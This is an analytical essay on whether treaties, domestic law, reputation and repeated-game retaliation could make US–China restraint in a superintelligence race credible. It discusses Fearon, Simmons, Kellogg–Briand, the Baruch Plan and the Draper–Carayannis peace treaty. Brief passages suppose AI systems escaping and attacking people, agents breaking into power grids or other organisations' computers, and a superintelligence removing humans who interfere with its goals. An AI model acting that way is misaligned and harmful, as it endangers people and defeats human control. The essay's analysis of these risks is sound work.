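Fearon's 1997 article *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests* distinguishes two ways a government can make its word more credible. It can sink costs, by giving something up in advance, or tie its hands, by arranging to suffer later if it breaks its word. Fearon was mostly thinking of threats and commitments to fight. In his model, leaders do better on average by tying their hands, although this also makes war more likely once a dispute has begun. The distinction also applies to promises of restraint, where the case for tying hands is even clearer.

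Suppose China restrains itself only if the United States first makes some sacrifice, and otherwise both race. For an American government with stag hunt payoffs, making the sacrifice improves the outcome from mutual racing (2) to mutual restraint (4). For one with prisoner's dilemma payoffs, which plans to cheat, it improves the outcome from mutual racing (2) to racing alone (4). Both gain 2, so both would accept a sacrifice of up to 2. China therefore can't use a sacrifice that hurts both kinds of government equally to tell which one it is dealing with, however large the sacrifice is.

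A sacrifice made in advance works better if it does more harm to a government that plans to cheat than to an honest one. Destroying advanced chips would be an example, since an honest government would have less use for them under the treaty, while a cheat would need them to win the race. It would also slow any later race, which is perhaps a better reason to do it. Spending a year persuading the Senate to approve a treaty takes political effort but doesn't hinder a secret programme.

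A treaty that ties governments' hands changes the payoffs directly. Suppose that in the prisoner's dilemma above, a government that breaks the treaty first loses 2, perhaps because voters punish it, but a government that races after its rival has broken the treaty loses nothing. The payoff for racing alone then falls from 4 to 2, below the 3 for mutual restraint, while the other payoffs stay the same. This turns the game into a stag hunt, in which each state does better by holding back if it is more than 50% sure that the other will too. If the loss were 5, that threshold would fall to 20%.

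Even if the burden of ratifying a treaty deters only some cheats, ratification can supply part of the confidence that each state needs. Suppose the United States thinks there is a 40% chance that China would keep a treaty if it ratified one. If China would ratify whether or not it intended to comply, ratification leaves the estimate at 40%. If ratification is burdensome enough to deter half of the governments that would cheat, the estimate rises to 0.4 / (0.4 + 0.3), or about 57%. That is enough for the United States to restrain itself in the standard stag hunt, where 40% was not.

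#### Domestic law

A government can make a treaty harder to abandon by turning it into domestic law. This matters for AI because companies do most of the building. If Congress made it a crime to train systems beyond some limit, an American company couldn't legally exceed that limit just because a president had lost interest in the treaty. Its lawyers would object, its employees could report it, and a public repeal of the law would warn China. A secret government project might escape most of these checks.

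The law does less to stop a president from leaving the treaty. A president can ratify a treaty only if two-thirds of the senators present agree, but presidents have withdrawn from treaties without asking the Senate again. When President Carter ended the defence treaty with Taiwan, members of Congress sued, and in 1979 the Supreme Court declined to stop him. An executive agreement wouldn't need the Senate's approval, but the next president could drop it just as quickly.

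In China, the Standing Committee of the National People's Congress decides whether to ratify or end important treaties. The Communist Party controls the committee, so the committee seems very unlikely to stop a leader who wanted to race. American law may therefore make an American promise somewhat more credible than a Chinese one, while American elections make it less credible. A treaty on superintelligence would have to outlast both Trump and Xi, but in Shenzhen Trump told Xi that they would never have a problem "as long as you and I are in charge", according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*.

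#### Reputation

A government that breaks one treaty may find it harder to get others. This matters to a state that wants trade deals and allies for decades, but Patell and Guest point out that a state expecting a decisive advantage might break the treaty anyway.

Reputation probably works better against small violations. If a government secretly trained a system slightly above an agreed limit and its rival found out, other states could still punish it. It is a separate question whether their retaliation could keep the treaty going.

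### Whether treaties change what states do

Governments comply with most of the treaties they join. In their 1996 article *Is the Good News about Compliance Good News about Cooperation?*, Downs, Rocke and Barsoom argued that this is often because the treaties require little more than states would have done anyway. If they are right, a defender of the fifth premise can't simply cite high compliance as evidence that signatures matter. They called a treaty "deep" if it makes states act very differently from how they would have acted without it. The deeper the treaty, the more a state gains by cheating, and the stronger the punishment needed to prevent it.

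A treaty to stop the race to superintelligence would require states to change their behavior about as much as any treaty does, since each would give up something it may see as the key to world power. States' high compliance with postal agreements is therefore poor evidence that they would keep it. By contrast, if neither government wanted a machine to launch a major operation without human approval, both would comply perfectly with the understanding on human control of military AI without changing their behavior.

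The best-known statistical dispute about what signing a treaty changes concerns money. Under Article VIII of the International Monetary Fund's founding agreement, governments promise not to restrict payments for ordinary international transactions, such as buying imports. Members can put off accepting this obligation. Beth Simmons's *International Law and State Behavior* (2000) compared those that had accepted it with those that hadn't, using data on well over a hundred countries across about three decades. She found that governments that had accepted it were less likely to impose restrictions, and were more likely to comply if others in their region did. She attributed this to reputation, since markets seemed to do more than the Fund to enforce the rule.

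Jana von Stein replied in *Do Treaties Constrain or Screen?* (2005) that the countries that accept Article VIII are unusual to begin with. The Fund encouraged governments to remove their restrictions before making the commitment, so those that made it had often removed many already. Von Stein used a statistical model of which governments sign to correct the estimate, and found that the commitment had little effect of its own. On this account, the treaty mostly sorts states into those that would comply anyway and those that wouldn't.

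In the same year, Simmons and Daniel Hopkins replied that a treaty can do both. They criticised the assumptions behind von Stein's correction and instead matched countries that had accepted the obligation with similar countries that hadn't. The treaty still appeared to change behaviour. Their answer seems persuasive, but matching can only account for differences that researchers have measured, and von Stein was worried about a government's private intention to comply, which is difficult to measure.

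*Do Arms Control Treaties Work?* (Fuhrmann and Lupu, 2016) found that states that ratified the Non-Proliferation Treaty were less likely to pursue nuclear weapons. Peaceful states might join because they already don't want the bomb, so the study estimated how inclined each state was to join treaties in general and adjusted for it. The result is encouraging, but most of the ratifying states had a stronger power watching them, and often an ally offering protection or threatening to withdraw it. No country can do the same to the United States or China. Hoffman and colleagues reviewed 224 studies in 2022 and concluded that most treaties outside trade and finance had failed to produce their intended effects.

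If von Stein is right, the fifth premise is doubtful, but a treaty that only sorts states might still help in a stag hunt. Each side would learn that the other is the kind of state that keeps such a treaty, which is much of what it needs to know before it restrains itself. But the sorting has to depend on something a cheat would find hard to accept. Governments that accepted Article VIII had usually changed their policies first, and others could see the change. The equivalent for AI would be for each government to stop some visible part of the race before signing, which neither has offered to do.

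### Promises in laboratories and role-played races

In experiments, cheap talk increases cooperation more than theory predicts, even in prisoner's dilemmas. David Sally's *Conversation and Cooperation in Social Dilemmas* (1995) combined 130 experimental treatments from 37 studies published between 1958 and 1992. A social dilemma is a game in which each person gains by being selfish but everyone does better if all cooperate. Letting participants discuss the game raised cooperation by about 40 percentage points.

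Daniel Balliet's *Communication and Cooperation in Social Dilemmas* (2010) combined 45 results and also found that communication had a large effect on cooperation, of about one standard deviation. The average participant who could communicate was more cooperative than roughly 84% of those who couldn't. Face-to-face discussion had an effect of 1.21 standard deviations, against 0.46 for written messages. Communication also helped more in larger groups.

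If the participants had cared only about money, talking should have had no effect in a one-off prisoner's dilemma. But people probably dislike breaking a promise, and they may come to care about someone they have just met. That lowers the payoff for cheating, so a promise binds them slightly. A game with the money payoffs of a prisoner's dilemma may therefore be a stag hunt for the people playing it.

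This seems less likely to happen between states. A leader who has shaken hands with a rival may feel some obligation, but the generals and company executives who run the programmes weren't in the room, and neither was the next leader. Some people would also feel obliged to break a promise if they thought their country's survival depended on it. The participants in these experiments were playing for small sums, while a state that cheated might hope to dominate the world. Balliet's results also suggest that communication helps less in smaller groups, and two governments are the smallest group possible.

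*Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) draws on 43 sessions of Intelligence Rising, a role-playing game that is closer to the real situation, though less controlled. The sessions took place between September 2020 and July 2024 and lasted almost 200 hours in total. There are usually four teams, two playing states and two playing technology companies. In each turn, every team chooses up to two policy actions and divides its research effort, without knowing what the others are doing that turn. Teams can keep actions secret, and a facilitator decides what happens.

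Cooperation was hard in these games and usually came only when governments took charge of their companies. Some teams agreed to slow down and concentrate on safety, but they struggled to trust each other and deception was common. Theft of AI models or the secrets behind them was one of the most frequent events. The race often split the players into American and Chinese blocs, and the losing side used military action to stop the winner deploying its system. Yet the games that ended well almost always involved coordination between rivals. The facilitators came to think that the best outcomes often required an agreement guaranteeing each side's autonomy. A state with a decisive advantage would find it hard to make a promise like this credible.

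This evidence is suggestive at best. Gruetzemacher and colleagues base their findings on patterns that three facilitators picked out from memory, helped by written records for 17 of the 43 games. The same three people helped design the game, judged the players' actions and co-wrote the paper, and they acknowledge that this may have steered the stories. Twenty-one of the games took place in Britain and seven in the United States, but none is listed in China, so the people playing China's government were mostly guessing. Many players also worked on AI risk or were training to, which could make them keener on agreements than real governments are. Players could also break treaties for fun, since doing so makes the game more exciting and has no real consequences.

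Still, the players broke agreements even though they knew a catastrophe could make everyone lose. That is some reason to doubt that shared danger and a chance to talk will be enough, even among people who take the danger seriously.

### The US–China dialogue

The dialogue and incident channel that the United States and China announced in September 2026 are near the low-stakes end of this scale. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the White House as saying that the next exchange would take place "by November 2026" and China's version as saying "in November 2026". The passages on AI contain no promise to slow down and nothing for the Senate to ratify. Neither government would lose much if the talks lapsed.

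The exchange had not taken place by 24 November, when Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026) still described it as scheduled for that month. UDN's *中美人工智慧對話 登場* gives the date as 27 November, which would just meet the deadline. Vice-Premier He Lifeng led the Chinese side and Bessent led the American side at the first session in September. Trump and Xi also discussed AI at a separate summit in Shenzhen on 19 November. Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) reports that Xi called for more coordination on AI safety and for AI to stay under human control, but mentions no new agreement on either.

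Kyle Chan of Brookings thinks an arms control treaty for AI is "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future", according to The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, suggests in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* that the dialogue's limited results in September may be close to the most relations now allow. He also thinks talking could help each government understand the risks. In a stag hunt, that understanding might reduce how much assurance each needs that the other will cooperate.

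The incident channel could become a commitment that is harder to break than the dialogue. Yuyuan Tantian's *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, a commentary from an account linked to Chinese state television, argues that reporting incidents can't remain a verbal promise. The two sides would need to agree on which incidents to report, how quickly, what information to share and what happens if one side doesn't report. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA that each government would first have to make its own companies report serious incidents. Rules like these would constrain both governments a little, since a company or an official could then expose a failure to report.

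Aumann's objection also applies to the channel. Suppose an American AI agent breaks into a Chinese power grid and Washington calls to say it was an accident, but a government that had ordered the attack would say the same. Christopher LaRoche, a researcher quoted in The Straits Times, says it is unclear how either government would assure the other that no deliberate attack was under way. The call would be more convincing if Washington also sent the agent's logs and offered to shut the agent down while Chinese engineers watched.

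## A universal peace treaty as the way out

The US–China dialogue requires very little of either government. A proposal at the other extreme would have nearly every state renounce war. Draper set it out in the 2020 preprint and published a revised version in 2022 with Elias Carayannis, who studies innovation at George Washington University. They call it the Universal Global Peace Treaty. They think the danger from superintelligence is more a political problem than a technical one, so they want states to give up war before the technology arrives. States that had done so would have less reason to arm a superintelligence or to attack a rival that was building one.

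### What states would promise

In the 2020 version, the main text of the treaty is a general commitment to lasting peace, with falling death tolls in armed conflict as the measure of progress. The specific promises are in five optional protocols:

1. not to declare or wage nuclear, biological, chemical or cyber war, including war enhanced by superintelligence;
2. not to declare or wage conventional war against another state;
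3. not to declare that a state of war exists;
4. to negotiate an end to existing international conflicts;
5. to negotiate an end to existing internal conflicts.

A state would have to accept at least one protocol. This makes the treaty easy to join, but a government could accept only the third and remain free to use every weapon listed in the first. The 2022 version closes this gap by ruling out all war between states in its main text and making only the promise about civil wars optional. Either version would come into force once 40 UN members had ratified it.

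The 2022 article adds a separate Cyberweapons and AI Convention, which has 15 articles, like the Biological Weapons Convention. Its members would promise never to develop, produce, stockpile, acquire or keep cyberweapons, or weapons that use AGI or superintelligence.

Together, the two agreements address all three forms of existential-level war. The treaty would make a war to stop a rival less likely, because states that joined and kept their promises would gradually show each other that their intentions were peaceful. Both agreements would forbid a war of domination, and Draper and Carayannis expect a state that started one to meet the most resistance if it had broken a law that nearly everyone accepted. A war that an AI system wages for its own ends is harder to prevent by treaty, since the system isn't a party to it, but Draper and Carayannis hope that the treaty would influence the system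 itself.

But the convention bans only weapons, and a superintelligence needn't be a weapon when a company builds it. An American laboratory could build one for office work and medical research without breaking either agreement, and the government could find military uses for it later. The race could therefore continue, along with the commitment problem that makes a rising state's promise not to attack hard to believe.

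A peace treaty could even make the race harder to stop. If both states fully trusted it, a state racing alone would no longer risk being attacked. That risk turned the prisoner's dilemma into a stag hunt in the earlier example of two equal rivals.

Draper and Carayannis mention the prisoner's dilemma only in passing. Among the self-interested reasons for signing, they list avoiding "a prisoner's dilemma regarding existential-level warfare". They don't give any payoffs or work out what each state would do after signing. The preprint leaves the repeated version of the game to future research. The 2022 article instead suggests studying the security dilemma, in which steps one state takes for its own safety make others feel less safe.

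The dilemma also gives each state a reason to break the treaty, so something else has to deter violations. In Draper and Carayannis's view, that deterrent is largely what other states would think of the violator.

### Why states join treaties on war

They take this idea from Mantilla's *Conforming Instrumentalists* (2017), which studies why the United States and Britain joined the Geneva Conventions of 1949. These conventions protect wounded soldiers, prisoners of war and civilians. Scholars had offered several explanations of why states accept such treaties, and each implies something different about a peace treaty.

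| Account | Why a state joins | What this implies for a peace treaty |
|---|---|---|
| Realist | It wants the applause, and will decide case by case whether to comply | States sign, then break it when that pays |
| Rational-institutionalist | It expects to gain in the long run from rules that others keep too | States keep it as long as others do |
| Constructivist | It believes in the rule, or wants to belong among the states that follow it | Some states keep it even when breaking it would pay |

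Mantilla found in government archives that self-interest and social pressure both influenced the decisions to sign and ratify. The two governments were less cynical than some realists assume, but cared more about how they looked to others than rational institutionalists usually acknowledge. He calls this mixture "conforming instrumentalism".

Draper and Carayannis report that American officials thought the United States shouldn't automatically abandon the rules whenever an enemy broke them, partly because they cared about "the court of public opinion". British officials thought that a civilised state ought to lead on a major treaty. The United States also wanted to ratify before the Soviet Union, to deny it a propaganda victory, but the Soviet Union ratified in 1954, the United States in 1955 and Britain in 1957.

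The rules on internal wars are a harder test, because they limited how the European empires could fight rebels at a time when those empires were starting to break up. Mantilla, in *Lawmaking under Pressure*, asks why states accepted them. They did so partly out of embarrassment. According to the Lauterpacht Centre for International Law (2020), the Soviet Union and its allies pressed for the rules and publicly scorned Britain and France for resisting. The British and French could see that the Soviet bloc was being hypocritical, but they were isolated and the conference was attracting publicity, so they gave way.

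But they had conceded for strategic reasons, not because they had changed their minds. The rule the conference produced, known as Common Article 3, doesn't define the conflicts it covers. Britain went on to treat its colonial war in Kenya as an "emergency". Half a century later, the Bush administration held that the article did not protect captured members of al-Qaeda, until the Supreme Court ruled in 2006 that it did.

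This history gives Draper and Carayannis some support. The pressure worked even though the state applying it was hypocritical, so Chinese calls for cooperation on AI might embarrass the US into concessions even if China doesn't mean them. But concern for their reputation got governments to join, not necessarily to comply. *Regulating Conflict*, a study of who ratified the Geneva treaties, treats ratifying and complying as separate stages. A government that signs to avoid embarrassment also has a reason to push for vague wording.

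The Geneva Conventions are also a much easier case than superintelligence. They didn't require the United States or Britain to give up any weapon that might have won a war, and they protected American and British prisoners too. Even so, the archives show that realist arguments prevailed when a provision was especially demanding. Draper and Carayannis likewise expect states to support their own treaty as long as its terms are not too onerous. A ban on superintelligence weapons might be the most onerous term ever put in a treaty, at least for a government that thinks such weapons would let it dominate the world.

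### The pact that outlawed war

States have already tried renouncing war. In August 1928, fifteen of them, including Germany, Italy and Japan, signed the Kellogg–Briand Pact in Paris. In its two main articles, the parties renounced war as an instrument of national policy and agreed to settle their disputes only by peaceful means. More than 60 states eventually joined, and the US Senate approved it by 85 votes to 1.

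The Pact had no inspectors, court or penalties. It also allowed war in self-defence, and Frank Kellogg, the American secretary of state, assured other governments before they signed that each state alone could decide when that was necessary. Japan invaded Manchuria in 1931 without declaring war, and described the invasion as self-defence. Italy invaded Ethiopia in 1935 and Germany invaded Poland in 1939.

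The Pact failed to prevent the next war, but Oona Hathaway and Scott Shapiro, two law professors at Yale, argue in *The Internationalists* (2017) that it changed the world. Before 1928, war was a lawful way to enforce a claim. A state that conquered territory could become its lawful owner, and a neutral country that imposed sanctions on only one side was breaking the law. In the seventeenth century, when the Dutch jurist Hugo Grotius was writing, the law even allowed enslavement, torture and pillage, according to an article from the American Academy in Berlin.

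Hathaway and Shapiro think the Pact undermined all of this. Once war was illegal, other states could refuse to recognise a conquest, as the United States did after Japan took Manchuria. They could punish an aggressor economically without going to war themselves. After 1945, the Allies could prosecute German leaders at Nuremberg for starting a war, and they undid most of the conquests made since the Pact. Hathaway and Shapiro count about one conquest every ten months between 1816 and 1928, and about one every four years after 1948.

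It is hard to say how much of the striking fall in conquest the Pact caused. The fall came mostly after 1945, when nuclear weapons, American power and growing trade also gave states reasons not to seize territory. The UN Charter repeated the Pact's ban on force and created a Security Council to enforce it. Perhaps the most plausible defence of the Pact is that it gave the victors of 1945 a principle to enforce that they might not otherwise have agreed on.

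Even if Hathaway and Shapiro are entirely right, the Pact took about two decades and a world war to have its effect. States that had broken it lost the war, and the winners rebuilt the law around it. A state that broke an AI treaty to win a decisive advantage might not lose, and then nobody could put it on trial. The Pact also made conquest less valuable, because other countries refused to recognise the new borders. That refusal would matter much less to a state that could dictate terms than to one that still needed to trade with them.

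Draper and Carayannis also have to explain what their treaty would add, since the UN Charter already bars its members from using force against each other except in self-defence or with Security Council authorisation. Draper calls the Charter a workaround and says a new treaty would symbolise peace more strongly. Symbols can have some effect on what governments find embarrassing. But the Charter already binds the United States and China, and neither is convinced that the other would never attack.

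### Who disarms first

The Baruch Plan of 1946 tried to control a weapon rather than just forbid its use. The United States then had about nine atomic bombs, and the Soviet Union had none but was working on one. On 14 June, Bernard Baruch, a financier representing the American government, presented the plan to the new UN Atomic Energy Commission. An international authority would own or manage every dangerous nuclear activity, starting with uranium mines, and would have the right to inspect the rest. No state could veto the punishment of a violator. The United States would stop making bombs and dispose of the ones it had, but only once the system was working.

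Five days later, Andrei Gromyko, the Soviet representative, proposed the opposite order. States would first sign a ban on atomic weapons and destroy all their stocks within three months of it taking effect. Controls would come later, and the Soviet Union would keep its veto.

Each side was asking the other to take the first big risk. If the United States went first, it would destroy its bombs, and the Soviet Union might then refuse to let inspectors in. If the Soviet Union went first, it would stop its own programme and show foreigners where its mines and factories were while the United States still had bombs to drop on them and could halt the process at any stage. The Soviet risk was also harder to reverse. The United States would still know how to rebuild the bombs it had dismantled, but the Soviet Union could not make the locations of its factories secret again.

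In December the commission approved a report based on the American plan by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. The plan went no further because Moscow could block it in the Security Council. The Soviet Union tested its own bomb in 1949. A better order of steps might not have saved the plan, since Stalin had sped up his bomb programme in August 1945 and may have wanted a bomb whatever Washington offered.

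Draper sees 1946 as a lost chance for lasting peace, and suggests in the preprint that a breakthrough in fusion energy, expected between 2025 and 2035, could provide another, much as fission did then. The Global Nobel Laureates Assembly's *Humanity at the Threshold* (2026), a declaration on AI and nuclear weapons, similarly says that the world missed a chance to avoid living in permanent fear of the bomb.

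The comparison gives some reason to negotiate early. As far as anyone knows, no state has a superintelligence, so none would have to destroy one and trust its rival to accept inspection afterwards. The problem of who goes first would still arise over chips, data centres and access to laboratories, but neither side would have to give up a finished weapon. This advantage would disappear as soon as one state built a superintelligence.

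The Universal Global Peace Treaty relies little on verification. Draper and Carayannis avoid the dispute over the Baruch Plan mainly by letting each state keep its capability and restricting how the state may use it. By contrast, the draft treaty that accompanies *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book calling for a halt to superintelligence, recognises in its preamble that its stability depends on verifying that every party complies.

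### Enforcement, companies and self-defence

Draper writes that the treaty must be enforceable, but also that its main text would be largely symbolic. If a state broke the first or second protocol, the United Nations would impose sanctions and could then approve armed action. Breaking any of the other three protocols would lead to sanctions at most. Draper acknowledges that the Charter already works roughly this way. This arrangement is weak in an AI race because the United States and China can each veto any sanctions or military action that the Security Council might order against them.

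There is also no guarantee that either would join. The 2022 article says that about 36 members of the United Nations have no armed forces, so these countries could almost bring the treaty into force by themselves, but a treaty among them wouldn't affect the race. *Global, selective, or both?*, an article on AI governance, argues that only global agreements are useful against an arms race in AI weapons, because if one country starts building them, the others have a reason to follow.

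Draper and Carayannis reply that treaties rarely start out universal. They expect major powers to gain prestige by sponsoring the treaty and lose it by opposing the treaty, so governments might compete to join. They also accept that one rogue state could undermine everyone else's restraint. They discuss this as a case of the "unilateralist's curse", the tendency for the most optimistic of many actors to go ahead when each can act alone. Their suggested remedies include deliberating together and deferring to others' judgement. These could help with a well-meaning government that had underestimated the danger, but would do little about one that understood it and wanted to win anyway.

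Draper openly leaves aside the problem of non-state actors, on the grounds that the treaty is for states. This is reasonable for a treaty about war, since companies don't usually start wars. But companies build the most advanced AI systems, and their agents broke into other organisations' computers in 2026. If one of their systems escaped and began attacking people, no government would have broken its promise of peace. A treaty could require each government to control the companies on its territory, but it would then have to specify what those companies may build, which would make it a different kind of treaty.

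The right of self-defence complicates a promise not to attack a rival. Article 51 of the UN Charter preserves this right "if an armed attack occurs", and a rival's training run isn't an armed attack. But governments have stretched this right before. In 1981, Israel bombed Iraq's Osirak nuclear reactor, claiming self-defence against a future Iraqi bomb. The Security Council unanimously condemned the raid but imposed no sanctions. A government that bombed a data centre to stop a superintelligence would probably make the same argument, and might find more sympathy because the danger would threaten more countries.

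A treaty could still prevent an attack when the decision is close. In the earlier example of preventive war, the declining state attacked if the two sides' losses, cA + 0.9cB, came to less than 3.55. Suppose they come to 3, so it attacks. If breaking a peace treaty would add a loss of 0.6 in trade and allies, the total is 3.6 and it does not attack. The treaty adds this loss only if other states treat the attack as a crime, and a convincing claim of self-defence would reduce it.

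### Whether a superintelligence would care

The most unusual part of the proposal is its intended effect on a superintelligence. Draper and Carayannis hope that the system would take the treaty as evidence of humanity's "coherent extrapolated volition", the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky's term for what people would want if they knew more, thought faster and were more like the people they wished to be. A system told to conquer the world might then conclude that its government was misusing it. A system with its own ambitions would consider who had signed the treaty and why, and whether it was part of the signatories' civilisation.

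They apply Mantilla's constructivist ideas to such a system in three ways. It might have absorbed peace as a value, as they imagine a system from Iceland would. It might fear disgracing itself and its country in a community of peaceful states. Or it might side with one bloc of countries against another, but respect the treaty because both blocs had ratified it. They also suggest letting a young superintelligence sign the treaty.

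One objection is that a superintelligence might not care about any of this. The 2022 article itself summarises the standard arguments that a highly intelligent system need not share human values, and that even one with harmless final goals might have reason to remove people who could interfere with those goals. States worry about their standing partly because they need each other. A system powerful enough to defeat everyone would have no such need, so it would respect the treaty only if its developers had managed to give it values that led it to do so. In that case, the treaty itself might make little difference.

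The idea is more promising for a system that mostly does what its makers intend. Suppose a laboratory trains its AI to refuse clearly illegal orders. A treaty banning wars of domination would make an order to plan such a war more clearly illegal, so the system might refuse it. That refusal would be a check on a leader who wanted to conquer other countries with as few human accomplices as possible.

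But the check might not survive political interference. In *The challenge of advanced cyberwar and the place of cyberpeace*, Carayannis and Draper (2023) call it "likely inevitable" that politicians will replace the ethical principles programmers give a superintelligence with national ones. They warn that a Chinese system might therefore have very different principles from an American or Russian one. Politicians who could remove a system's compassion could presumably also remove its respect for treaties.

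Draper admits that there is probably little hope for humanity if a superintelligence takes a purely realist view of the world, but ends by suggesting that even a 10% improvement might be enough to sway it. The treaty text would cost almost nothing to write, so a small chance of success could justify the effort. The effort would be less justified if governments took the treaty as a reason to spend less on making AI systems controllable.

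### Standing against a decisive advantage

The proposal depends, in the end, on whether a government would give up a decisive advantage to protect its good name. Suppose that breaking the treaty gives a state a probability q of getting a decisive advantage, which it values at G more than keeping the treaty. If the attempt fails, the others find out and the state loses K in standing, including the trade and alliances that go with it. If it succeeds, the others may be just as disgusted, but they can no longer make it pay. Leaving out the risk of losing control, the state breaks the treaty if

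qG > (1 − q)K.

Its standing must therefore be worth at least q / (1 − q) times the advantage to deter it. If the chance of success is 10%, a standing worth one-ninth of the advantage is enough. At 50%, the state must value its standing as much as dominating the world, and at 80%, four times as much. Concern for standing deters fairly well when success is unlikely, but it is weakest against a state that is confident of winning, which is the one the others most need to deter.

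This may be a little unfair to governments, since some leaders would hate to be remembered as treaty-breakers even if nobody could punish them. If the loss of standing hurt just as much after a victory, K would have to be at least qG to deter them, or 80% of the value of the advantage when the chance of success is 80%. That is still a lot to expect from concern about reputation. Leaders can also tell themselves that history will forgive them, particularly if they expect to control how it is written.

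Draper and Carayannis's better reply is that outrage creates resistance. If breaking a nearly universal treaty united other countries against the offender, a lead big enough to overpower one rival might not be enough to overpower them all. If their resistance cut the chance of success from 50% to 20%, the standing needed to deter the state would fall from the full value of the advantage to a quarter of it. But the other countries would have to discover the breach before the system was finished and be willing to act.

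## Whether the threat of retaliation can keep a treaty

A state that breaks an AI treaty risks retaliation from its rival as well as criticism from the rest of the world. If the United States starts racing, China can start too, without a court ruling or a Security Council vote. The threat of retaliation can't deter cheating in a prisoner's dilemma played only once, because the game ends before anyone can retaliate. But governments deal with each other year after year, so one that gains by cheating now may lose more in the race that follows.

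### Restraint without an enforcer

Suppose the two states play the prisoner's dilemma every month, indefinitely. Let T be a state's monthly payoff for racing alone, R its payoff for mutual restraint and P its payoff for mutual racing. (In the earlier table, these are 4, 3 and 2.) Each state follows a "grim trigger" strategy, restraining itself until the other races and then racing forever. The discount factor, δ, now applies from one month to the next.

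- A state that keeps the treaty gets R every month, for a total of R/(1 − δ).
- A state that cheats gets T this month and P every month after that, for a total of T + δP/(1 − δ).

Multiplying both totals by 1 − δ shows that keeping the treaty is at least as good if R ≥ (1 − δ)T + δP, or

δ ≥ (T − R)/(T − P).

With payoffs of 4, 3 and 2, δ must be at least one half. The threat is believable because a state whose rival is racing does best to race anyway.

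Repetition doesn't guarantee restraint, since two states that expect each other to race every month will still race. A government choosing between the grim trigger and racing from the start is in effect playing a stag hunt. By the rule b / (a + b), it should choose the grim trigger only if it thinks the chance that its rival has done the same is at least (1 − δ)/δ. That is about 67% if δ is 0.6 but only 11% if δ is 0.9, so patient governments need much less assurance.

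Between states, δ combines patience with the chance that the relationship continues. A government that values next month 1% less than this one, and sees a 5% chance that the game will end before then, has a δ of 0.99 × 0.95, or about 0.94. A leader's δ may be lower than the country's, because leaders leave office.

Axelrod and Keohane (1985), in *Achieving Cooperation under Anarchy*, treat this "shadow of the future" as one of three main influences on whether states cooperate without a world government, along with how far their interests overlap and how many states are involved. The future matters most when states look far ahead, the stakes stay much the same from round to round, and each state learns quickly and reliably what the others have done. A race to superintelligence could fail to meet any of these conditions.

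### Delayed detection

If the rival takes k months to notice the cheating and respond, the cheat gets T for k months before its payoff falls to P. The condition becomes

δ^k ≥ (T − R)/(T − P).

| Months before the rival responds | Smallest monthly δ that keeps the treaty |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 |
| 3 | 0.794 |
| 12 | 0.944 |
| 24 | 0.972 |

A monthly δ of 0.944 compounds to one half over a year, so a government with that δ cares half as much about next year as about this one. Most governments are probably more patient than that about national security, which makes the requirement less demanding than it looks. If impatience were the only problem, a treaty could survive a year of undetected cheating.

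However, the formula assumes that retaliation leaves the two states level. A state that has raced secretly for a year keeps its head start when the other joins in, and a year is longer than ChinaTalk's estimate of the US lead. If the head start made mutual racing worth 2.5 to the cheating state instead of 2, δ would have to be about 0.967. If it made mutual racing worth 3 or more, no amount of patience would be enough, because the cheating state would be at least as well off after retaliation as it was under the treaty.

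### When the winner can't be punished

Retaliation can deter only a state that is still weak enough to suffer from it. A state with a decisive advantage could ignore or forbid its rival's attempt to catch up. An existential-level war would also leave nobody able to punish anyone, so a government that expects one has less of a future to protect and more reason to cheat.

Suppose both states knew that one of them would win the race in exactly 24 months. In month 24 there would be no later month in which to punish cheating, so both would race. In month 23, each would know that the other would race the next month whatever happened, so the threat of retaliation would not deter them and both would race then too. The same reasoning applies to every earlier month, so both would race from the first month. The result is the same if they know only a date by which the race must be over.

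Real people don't always reason like this. Soon after Flood and Dresher devised the prisoner's dilemma, they had the economist Armen Alchian and the mathematician John Williams play it 100 times. The two men often cooperated, though neither was risking his country's survival.

Nobody knows when a superintelligence will arrive, so the argument doesn't apply directly. An uncertain ending still weakens the threat. Let h be the chance each month that a state racing alone wins for good and goes on getting 4. The condition is then

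[δ(1 − h)]^k ≥ (T − R)/(T − P).

If the rival takes a year to respond, even a perfectly patient state will cheat when h is above about 5.6%, since it is then more likely than not to win before the response. Patience doesn't prevent this, because a patient government also puts a high value on winning permanently. If permanent victory were worth 10 a month instead of 4, a perfectly patient state would cheat once its chance of winning before the response passed one in eight.

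These calculations leave out the danger of racing, which Abraham and colleagues include. In the earlier example from their model, first place was worth 10, second place was worth 2, and accelerating brought a shared loss of 2, which made a single choice a prisoner's dilemma. In their repeated version, if one country accelerates, its rival responds by accelerating permanently. If ordinary progress brings the same benefit at either speed, the country that accelerates first gains an advantage only if AGI arrives before its rival responds, but it suffers the loss whenever AGI arrives. With a 10% chance of AGI in each round and a response after one round, both countries hold back as long as that loss is above 0.24.

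So retaliation can sustain restraint even though AGI ends the game, as long as AGI is unlikely to arrive while the cheat is racing alone. If the rival needs 12 rounds to respond, the cost must be above about 1.7, which leaves little margin. In the example, second place also counts as a modest success. If it instead meant subjugation, worth −50, the cost would have to exceed 1.8 if the rival responded after one round, and about 12.9 if it responded after 12.

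### Dividing the race into small steps

The economist Thomas Schelling suggested a way to turn a one-time exchange into a repeated one. In *The Strategy of Conflict*, first published in 1960, Schelling (1980) imagines two parties who each agree to give a million dollars to the Red Cross if the other does. Each is tempted to let the other pay first and then keep its own money. If they split the million into many small gifts, each can test the other's good faith without risking more than one small gift, and can stop as soon as the other stops.

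The United States and China could similarly take advanced chips out of service a few thousand at a time, with each side removing its next batch only if the other had removed its last one. Schelling also recommends practising on minor agreements, so that each side can show it understands the long-term value of trust. The incident channel might be one such agreement.

The last gift is still a problem, because no later gift depends on it. Schelling's method helps mainly by making that gift too small to be worth cheating over. But the steps can't shrink too fast. If each step matters only q times as much as the one before, δq replaces δ in the formula. With δ at 0.9 and steps that halve each time, δq is 0.45, below the required 0.5.

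Chips are easy to divide, but the advantage from a superintelligence may not be. If a system gives a decisive advantage only above some level of capability, the step that reaches that level could be worth more than all the earlier steps combined. A state could then cooperate on the earlier steps and cheat on that one.

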